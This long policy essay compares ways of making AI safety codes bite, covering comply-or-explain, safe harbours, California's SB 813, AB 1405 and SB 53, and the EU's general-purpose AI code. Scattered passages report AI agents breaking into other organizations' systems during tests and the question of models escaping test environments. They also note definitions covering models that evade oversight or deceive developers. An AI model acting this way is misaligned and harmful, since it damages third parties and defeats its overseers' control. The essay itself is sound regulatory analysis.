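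The second text follows the FRC's advice for a similar case. The UK code recommends that an outsider help review the board's performance at least every three years, but some companies use an internal questionnaire instead. The FRC wants these companies to give the date of their last external review, their reason for not holding another, the method they used instead, their plans for the next external review and some of the internal findings. The developer covers most of these points but doesn't say when an outsider last tested one of its models.

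| What the regulator wants to do | With the first explanation | With the second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Check the facts | It can confirm only that some testing took place. | It can check the dates, the number of users, the session records and the test results. |
| Judge the alternative | It does not know what the experts tested. | It can ask whether the restrictions make up for the missing test. |
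| Follow up | It has no date to wait for. | It can ask for the new firm's report on 7 April. |
| Punish a false statement | It would have to prove that the testing was not "thorough". | It can compare each claim with the developer's records. |

The second explanation is informative, but the decision it explains may still be wrong. An official could reasonably ask why 900 employees needed the model in March instead of five weeks later. The first explanation gives the official much less to question, and it is legally safer for the developer because it contains hardly anything that could turn out to be false. A developer with a good lawyer may therefore prefer it unless the law specifies what an explanation must contain and treats an incomplete one as a violation.

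Developers might object that publishing details of their safeguards would help attackers. British companies raised a similar worry about a new provision under which boards must declare whether their most important internal controls work. According to Mondaq's *Reporting Under Provision 29 UK Corporate Governance Code*, the FRC replied that a declaration should focus on how the company checked its controls and what it found, and need not disclose the technical controls themselves. An AI developer could publish a similar statement and give the regulator the rest in confidence.

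Explanations would have to come earlier than they do in company law. An annual report is early enough for most questions about a board, since its membership usually changes slowly. An AI developer would have to send the regulator its explanation before the 900 employees got access, because by the following spring the model might already have caused harm.

### When should the regulator refuse an explanation?

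Under a pure comply-or-explain rule, the regulator can punish a developer for saying nothing or lying, but not for giving a bad reason. It could still publish criticism of bad reasons, or inspect the developers with the weakest explanations first. If it can also reject a reason and order the developer to comply, the provision is compulsory, with exemptions for developers that can justify them. This much stronger power would bring back the constitutional questions about private rules unless a public body had approved the provision.

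A code can make some provisions compulsory and leave others on a comply-or-explain basis. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues suggest deciding by comparing how often companies give specific explanations for departing from a provision with how often they give none. Many companies had good reasons for not appointing a senior independent director, so flexibility was useful for that provision. But 98% of companies already met the minimum share of non-executive directors, and those that did not were more likely to say nothing than to give a specific reason. Making that provision compulsory would have removed little useful flexibility.

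A regulator could run the same test on an AI code after a year or two, but with so few developers it would have to read the explanations as well as count them. If most developers arranged external tests and the rest offered only general assurances, the provision would be ready to be made compulsory. If several developers described different methods that seemed equally safe, requiring a single method might do more harm than good.

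The test works less well where one bad decision could be catastrophic. Morrison's shareholders could wait for a profit warning and then replace the board. A regulator that waited for an accident to expose an inadequate explanation might have no comparable remedy, so it would need the power from the start to refuse explanations for the most dangerous departures.

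## How do safe harbours encourage firms to follow a code?

Comply or explain makes a firm justify any departure from a code. A safe harbour instead rewards firms that follow an approved code with a legal advantage, such as a presumption of compliance or a defence in court. Most safe harbours have the same structure:

1. A law puts a general duty on every firm, such as a duty to take reasonable care.
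2. A legislature or regulator approves a code that shows one way to meet the duty.
3. A firm that follows the code is in a better legal position if someone accuses it of breaching the duty.

Under a safe harbour, all firms have a legal duty, but they can meet it without following the code. Suppose the law requires AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent the theft of their models, and an approved code says that two employees must authorize any copying. A non-signatory may protect its models differently, but if someone steals them, it has to defend its own method, whereas a developer that followed the code can point to its compliance. Because following the code is voluntary, a safe harbour mostly avoids the constitutional objection to private rules.

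### Four kinds of advantage

A law can encourage firms to follow a code by reversing the burden of proof for those that don't. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to protect its workers so far as is "reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive can approve codes of practice on how to do this, including codes written by others. Under Section 17, breaking an approved code is not an offence in itself. But if prosecutors prove that an employer did not follow a relevant provision, the court must treat the point which that provision covers as proved, unless the employer shows that it met the legal requirement in another way. Section 17 adds less than it seems to, because Section 40 already makes an accused employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

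The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 mainly requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. An industry group can submit its own guidelines to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). If the FTC approves them after public comment, a company that follows them is "deemed to be in compliance" with the FTC's rules. The group must review its members at least once a year and discipline those that break the guidelines.

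Under Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a company sued over a data breach has an "affirmative defense" if it can prove that its written security programme reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The defence covers tort claims that poor security caused the breach, but not claims for breach of contract. When a publisher revises its framework, companies have a year to conform to the new edition. The legal standard therefore updates automatically, but a company that doesn't follow the new edition loses only its defence.

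Some safe harbours offer firms lighter supervision or the possibility of smaller fines. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, authorities deciding on a fine must consider the company's "adherence to approved codes of conduct". In the United States, OSHA exempts sites in its Voluntary Protection Programs from routine inspections, although it still investigates complaints and serious accidents. Firms find these advantages harder to value in advance because the regulator keeps much of its discretion.

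### How large should the reward be?

A larger reward attracts more firms to a code, but it can make them less careful once they have joined. Suppose an AI developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $2 billion lawsuit, an expected cost of $40 million a year. Certification under a code costs $15 million a year and, to keep the example simple, does not make the developer's models safer. The developer is considering an extra precaution that would halve the chance of an accident.

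| Legal effect of certification | Expected liability | Net gain from certification | Liability saved by the extra precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | −$15 million | $20 million |
| Evidence that defeats one claim in ten | $36 million | −$11 million | $18 million |
| A presumption that defeats half of all claims | $20 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| A complete defence | $0 | $25 million | $0 |

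If the precaution costs $16 million and certification has little or no effect in court, the developer does best to buy the precaution and skip certification. With the presumption, it does slightly better to get certified and skip the precaution, at a total cost of $35 million compared with $36 million for the precaution alone. With the complete defence, it does much better to get certified and skip the precaution, because certification alone costs only $15 million.

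A strict code can avoid this problem by requiring the precaution itself. The value of a strong safe harbour therefore depends on who writes the code and who checks compliance.

### Weak checks on children's privacy

Uptake and quality are both hard to measure. Ohio has no register of companies that rely on its defence, because a company claims it only after being sued. European regulators approved the first two EU-wide data protection codes, both for cloud computing, in 2021, three years after the GDPR took effect. The longer record of the children's privacy programmes is not encouraging.

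The FTC has approved seven of these programmes since 2001. One of the best known belongs to TRUSTe, a company that sells privacy certifications. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 after the FTC accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised for its privacy seals. In 2016 Viacom, Mattel and JumpStart paid a total of $835,000 in settlements with New York's attorney general over illegal tracking on children's websites. Hasbro, which belonged to an approved programme, also settled but paid no penalty. A year later TRUSTe paid $100,000 to settle claims that it had not properly checked for such tracking on children's sites run by its customers.

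Another programme, run by Aristotle International, gave up its approved status in 2021 after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members adequately. The game company Miniclip kept claiming to belong to a third programme for about four years after its membership ended. In 2025 the FTC amended its rules to require programmes to publish lists of their members, which makes such claims easier to check.

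*Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes et al., 2018) tested 5,855 free Android apps for children and found that most were potentially breaking the law. Apps from companies with an approved certification did not appear to comply better than the rest. The study gives little reason to presume that a certified app complies, though it cannot show how those companies would have behaved without certification.

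### Private certification for AI

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a safe harbour for AI developers. A developer could choose to have a private body certify that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would not be liable in tort when customers misused its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, for example, the victim could not sue the developer in tort. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

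The government would authorize and oversee several of these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball thinks this would reveal which approach works best, and that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He also prefers to regulate companies rather than individual models, because developers now update their models almost weekly.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also proposes that private regulators compete, but it would require every company to hire one. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Companies could choose which regulator to hire, but they could not stay out and accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits, as Ball's plan allows.

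### How California's safe harbour shrank

California's SB 813 began as a plan very close to Ball's. Its sponsor was Fathom, an organization that hoped to become a certifier and where Ball was a fellow. The legal benefit the bill offered changed greatly before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

| Version | Who would oversee the certifiers | Legal benefit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | A complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
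| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The attorney general | A presumption that the developer took due care, which contrary evidence could overcome |
| January and June 2026 | A new state commission | None |
| Enacted in September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | A court may take an audit into account |

The original defence would have protected anyone who used a certified model, not only its developer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but sends them onto the streets anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the developer. The committee also objected that certified developers would do no more than certification required, because they would have little financial reason to.

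The committee's amendments replaced the defence with a presumption that protected only developers. Later drafts dropped the presumption too, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. By January 2026 the trade association TechNet was complaining that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of the system under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

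This is a very small benefit. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025 that a company could already cite its compliance with good standards as evidence of reasonable care. The new clause should mainly prevent arguments over whether an audit is relevant. It may even help plaintiffs, because it covers any audit under an identified standard, whether or not the system did well. A developer that refuses an audit is also better off than a British employer that ignores an approved code, since the act does not shift the burden of proof and rules out liability solely for failing to meet a standard.

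The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives its main requirements:

- From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law.
- Auditors may not review their own work or seek a job with a client during the audit. Someone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months may not work on its audit.
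- The auditor must give the client a signed report that describes any deficiencies and anything the auditor could not assess.
- The agency can remove an auditor for a violation and refer the case to the attorney general.

AB 1405 has its own safe harbour, which deems licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards to have met the law's rules on reports and independence. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. The law does not require anyone to publish the audit report.

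Neither law gives developers anything to use in December 2026, and for now their main purpose is to create a supply of credible auditors. Four industry groups described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The committee inferred that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of a robust framework for who may conduct them, what standards they must apply and how to keep auditors independent, competent and accountable. If the state requires audits later, it will already have a register of auditors and rules for their conduct. The register may be expensive, since officials estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

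### Will certifiers compete to be lenient?

The Senate committee's other main objection was that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards. Suppose one certifier tests each model for six weeks and rejects one in five, while another takes a week and passes every model. If both certificates give the same protection in court, a developer that wants only the protection will choose the second certifier.

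Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, similarly found that websites with TRUSTe's general privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it. But sites with a competing seal from the Better Business Bureau were slightly more trustworthy than average. At least one certifier stayed selective despite competition, but the least trustworthy firms could choose a more lenient one. A safe harbour makes this worse because a lenient certificate gives a firm legal protection even after the public has stopped trusting the certificate.

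Supporters of private certification reply that the government can withdraw a bad certifier's authorization. The first draft of SB 813 let the attorney general do this if a certified model caused significant harm. This threat works only if officials check certifiers' work and are willing to act. The FTC went twenty years before one of its children's privacy programmes lost approval. A state might have only three AI certifiers. If it shut one down, several large developers could lose their protection at once, including some that had done nothing wrong, so officials might hesitate. Smaller penalties for certifiers, such as fines, would be easier to use.

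There is better evidence for changing who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported falsely that emissions were within the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 of these plants. For about half of them, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

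The effect might be smaller in AI, where an auditor's findings are harder to check than a smoke measurement. But AI auditors have the same incentive to please their clients, and California has only partly removed it. SB 813 forbids payments that depend on an assessment's result, but a developer can still choose its auditor and hire a different one the next year. Anthropic has suggested paying evaluators from government or pooled funds, though developers could still choose their evaluators under that arrangement.

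Random assignment would address both, but it would remove much of the competition that Ball, Hadfield and Clark want. As a compromise, developers could choose their certifier, while the regulator retests a random sample of certified models and publishes how often each certifier missed something serious. Certifiers could still compete on speed and method, but a lenient one would be much easier to identify before an accident.

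## What happens to AI developers that refuse to sign the EU's code?

California's SB 813 gives developers little legal reason to hire an auditor. The European Union gives them more reason to sign its code of practice, but Meta has still refused, so the EU is currently the best place to see what happens to a developer that doesn't sign.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning any company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Signatories must still comply with the Act, as Kroet (2025) reported when the first 26 companies signed, and so must providers that refuse to sign.

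The binding duties are in two articles:

- Article 53 covers all general-purpose models. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.
- Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The provider must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model from theft and tampering.

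The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold in US statutes. A developer that gives such a model away must still comply with Article 55. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, so a company's current duties depend partly on when it released each model.

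### What a signatory promises

The code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and the one on safety and security corresponds to Article 55. Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory must:

1. write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
2. analyse the model's systemic risks, always including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control
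3. decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it stays within that limit
4. put safeguards on the model and protect it from thieves
5. send the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release
6. make specific people responsible for managing the risks, and give them enough staff, money and computing power
7. report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach

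The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about the sixth promise and includes a detailed checklist. It distinguishes the people who own a risk from those who oversee it, those who support and monitor its management, and those who provide assurance.

The third promise resembles the Seoul commitments and has the same weakness, since the company still chooses the limit. Under the EU code, though, officials see the framework and the model report and can ask about them. According to METR's list, Mistral AI never published the framework it had promised in Seoul, but as a signatory of the code it must send one to the AI Office if it has a model with systemic risk.

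A signatory can use its adherence to the code to show that it complies with the AI Act. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) calls this a presumption of compliance, which is slightly too strong. The Act reserves that presumption for harmonised European standards, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the code as a bridge until those standards exist. The code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

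A developer that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that the developer compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. A developer that rejected the code may therefore still have to go through it provision by provision.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, its official page on the code, lists 21 full signatories:

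- from North America, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER
- AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias, most of them European

An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 signatories. Eight have since been removed, including Lawise and Cyber Institute, and AI Studio Delta has been added. None of the eight was a well-known developer of frontier models, so their absence hardly changes the code's coverage of frontier developers. Only eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have signed the whole EU code.

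Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the AI Act and would hold back frontier AI in Europe. His second point has some basis. For example, the code sets deadlines of two or five days and normally requires outside testers, while Article 55 does neither. But a company that objects only to the code's extra details can decline them and still comply with the Act in its own way. In July 2026 Meta did join a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, as Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reported.

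Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. The Commission replied that xAI must therefore show in other adequate ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

No large Chinese developer is on the list. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are all absent, although Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments. None of them seems to have explained its decision publicly.

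The European Commission has told developers that refuse to sign the code to expect stricter checks, according to UGGC Avocats. It promised to focus on whether signatories adhere to the code (*AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025).

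### An inquiry into two developers

Suppose a company that signed the EU's code and one that refused each release a model with systemic risk, and criminals use both to attack hospitals. The AI Office opens an inquiry into each company.

| Stage | Signatory | Refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | It shows that it followed the safety and security chapter. | It shows that its own measures satisfy Article 55, probably by comparing them with the code. |
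| Information request (Article 91) | The AI Office already has its framework and model report, so the questions can be narrower. | The guidelines warn that it may receive more requests, and more detailed ones. |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office can test the model or appoint experts to do so, for example if the documents are insufficient. | The same powers apply, but the guidelines warn of more requests for access. |
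| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The Commission can require it to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. | The same |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission must take the company's commitments under the code into account. | The same maximum, but with no such commitments to consider |

The Commission has almost the same legal powers over companies that refuse to sign the code as over those that sign. Refusing mainly makes the early stages of an inquiry longer and less predictable, which could matter to a company that wants to release a new model every few months. Neither refusing to sign nor breaking the code is an offence. The Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act or obstructing an inquiry.

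The 3% limit exceeds €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million. Based on its 2024 revenue of about $164.5 billion, Meta's maximum fine would be about $4.9 billion. A fine that large is a serious threat if Meta expects the Commission to impose it.

Refusing also has an advantage. If both developers took eight days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, the signatory would clearly have missed the code's five-day deadline, while the refuser could argue that eight days was not an "undue" delay. The AI Office might use the code's deadline as a guide to what is reasonable, but it would have to justify applying that deadline to a company that never accepted the code.

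A complaint can also start an inquiry. Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model can report its developer to the AI Office, according to Mondaq, and the office has set up a tool for whistleblowers. These channels may be especially useful against developers that refuse to sign, since the AI Office knows less about their internal practices.

### The first requests

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. The AI Office says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor, but it used its formal powers within weeks.

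Sources disagree about when the Commission sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they went out on 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent them that week. The confusion may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that she wrote about the rules on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

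The Commission sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models, asking how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It sent separate questions to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers did not receive the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Cooperating with the Commission may therefore do more than signing the code to protect a company from a formal request.

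According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. It can also be fined for inaccurate or misleading answers.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified two of them as OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories. Their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests that summer. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report.

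On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the AI Office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

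### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The incidents may have exposed a gap in the law. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that an unreleased model was still in development when it broke out. The Commission could reasonably reply that, under its guidelines, the duties on systemic risk cover a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run. An attack on another company's live systems is also hard to describe as a purely internal test. No court has decided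 whether the exclusion would apply in such a case.

Whether Article 55 of the Act applies before a model is released matters more for developers that refused to sign the code. OpenAI and Anthropic promised under the code to manage risks during development as well as after release, but Meta did not. If a court read the Act narrowly, Meta would have no duty under Article 55 for an unreleased model, while signatories would still have a voluntary commitment, which the Commission could monitor but not enforce with a fine.

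### Could the Commission bind everyone to the code?

Article 56(6) of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, allows the Commission to approve a code and "give it a general validity within the Union". It would do this through an implementing act, a detailed EU rule that a committee of member states can block. The article does not require the code's signatories to represent a minimum share of the industry.

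This is probably not an extension order, although it sounds like one. Under the Act's preamble, providers that choose not to rely on a code should be able to prove compliance by other adequate means. EU data protection law also uses the phrase "general validity", for codes that are valid throughout the EU, but companies still decide whether to adopt them. If the phrase means the same in the AI Act, general validity would strengthen the code's legal standing without forcing Meta to follow it.

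The power seems to have survived the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act on 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the provisions on general-purpose models continue as planned, and mentions no change to Article 56. It summarises only the main amendments, so a smaller change is possible. The Omnibus gave the AI Office more powers, including the power to inspect premises, over some products that developers build on their own models, such as chatbots. Those powers apply whether or not the developer has signed the code.

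The Commission does not appear to have given the code general validity. In August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was adequate, but that is a separate decision. The Commission's page still describes the code as voluntary.

Article 56(9) of the 2024 text also gives the Commission a stronger power, the power to write common rules for applying Articles 53 and 55 if no code is ready in time or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. This resembles the Australian regulator's power to replace a weak industry code with her own standard. For the Commission to use its power now, the AI Office would presumably have to reverse its view that the code is adequate.

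### Is the code binding in practice?

Some of the code's requirements are starting to affect companies that did not sign it. Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way. If he is right, the AI Office is asking for more than the Act, which requires non-signatories to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55 but not to match each chapter. In November, Virkkunen told journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing. Article 55 does not mention outside experts, but the code does. Her remark has no legal force, though it suggests that the Commission may interpret the Act through the code.

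The evidence against calling the code binding is stronger so far. Meta has stayed out for more than sixteen months without any publicly known penalty, and xAI still rejects two of the three chapters. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only the last four of those months, so the lack of a penalty may reflect timing more than tolerance. But the two companies that have publicly faced the hardest questions are both signatories, and they faced them because of their accidents. Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether it had received a request.

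For now, the code serves as a benchmark, and a developer that refuses to sign can depart from it if it persuades the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. How hard that is depends on how well officials can check what developers tell them. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarizes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its information requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

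If the Commission rejected a non-signatory's methods mainly because they differed from the code, the code would become close to compulsory. As of late November, the only enforcement steps the Commission had reportedly taken were requests for information.

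## How do SB 53 and other state laws turn voluntary frameworks into duties?

The EU's code sets out in some detail how signatories should manage the risks of their most capable models. California's SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but lets the developer decide most of its contents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

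Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models, and SB 53 adopts some of their recommendations.

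### Who must write a framework

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the act, which distinguishes two groups:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a company can cross the threshold by improving an older model.
- A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large developers need a framework.

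The revenue test counts affiliates' revenue but not money raised from investors, so a small laboratory inside a large technology group qualifies as large, while a start-up that has raised billions but sold very little does not. Business groups objected to the test, arguing that a small company can build a dangerous model and citing DeepSeek as an example. The legislature conceded in the act that smaller companies' models might one day need further legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

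The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

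A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
2. setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards
4. reviewing the risk assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
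6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased models from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that staff carry all of this out
10. managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight

The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. When it releases a model, it must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts at release, such as the model's intended uses.

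### Which accidents a developer must report

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. It covers a catastrophe that has happened, and the theft of a model or a loss of control over one if this kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

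The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if its agents had deceived the company in this way or if the damage had amounted to a catastrophe. By contrast, the EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies whether or not anyone is hurt. An earlier draft of SB 53 defined some kinds of incident more broadly, but legislators limited them to cases that caused harm.

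Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Officials may learn more from these summaries, but the summaries are confidential, so researchers and journalists cannot use them to check what the company says in public.

### What became law and what did not

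The table compares SB 53 with the commitments that developers made in Seoul in 2024.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one by February 2025 | Publish one and keep it up to date | Became law |
| Thresholds | Decide when a risk becomes intolerable | Describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities | Became law in a weaker form |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risk below the threshold | No such duty | Dropped |
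| Changes | Explain them publicly | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Became law |
| Breaking the framework | No penalty | A fine of up to $1 million per violation | New |
| Accidents | No reporting deadline | Report critical incidents within 15 days | New |
| Internal use | No regular reports to a government | Send regular summaries to the state | New |
| Whistleblowers | No legal protection | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | New |

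The most important omission from SB 53 is a requirement that developers promise to stop under certain conditions. If a developer includes such a condition in its framework, SB 53 obliges it to comply, but only until it removes the condition. Anthropic dropped its main commitment to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. The act did not forbid this but required Anthropic to publish a justification.

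The legislature also weakened the bill before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the main cuts. Legislators removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, so an outside tester who reports a danger lacks the protection that an employee on the safety team has.

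### A weak framework and a broken one

Suppose two large developers publish frameworks. Firm A writes that it tests new models for catastrophic risks "where appropriate", takes "proportionate" measures and does not currently use outside evaluators. Firm B promises that an independent organization will test every new model for six weeks before release. When a competitor launches a better product, Firm B releases a new model after only four weeks of testing.

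Firm B has clearly violated SB 53, because the act penalizes a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Firm A probably has not, even though nobody outside the company has tested its model, because its framework addresses outside evaluators by stating that it uses none. The committee's analysis supports this reading, since it describes the bill as setting no particular standards and requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The attorney general could argue that Firm A's text is too vague to describe any approach, but the outcome of such a dispute over the document's quality would be uncertain.

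Firm B could also have stayed within the law by changing six weeks to four before the release and publishing a justification. Because it would have 30 days to publish, the public might not learn of the change until the model was on sale. The act is unclear on whether a developer may rely on a revision before publishing it.

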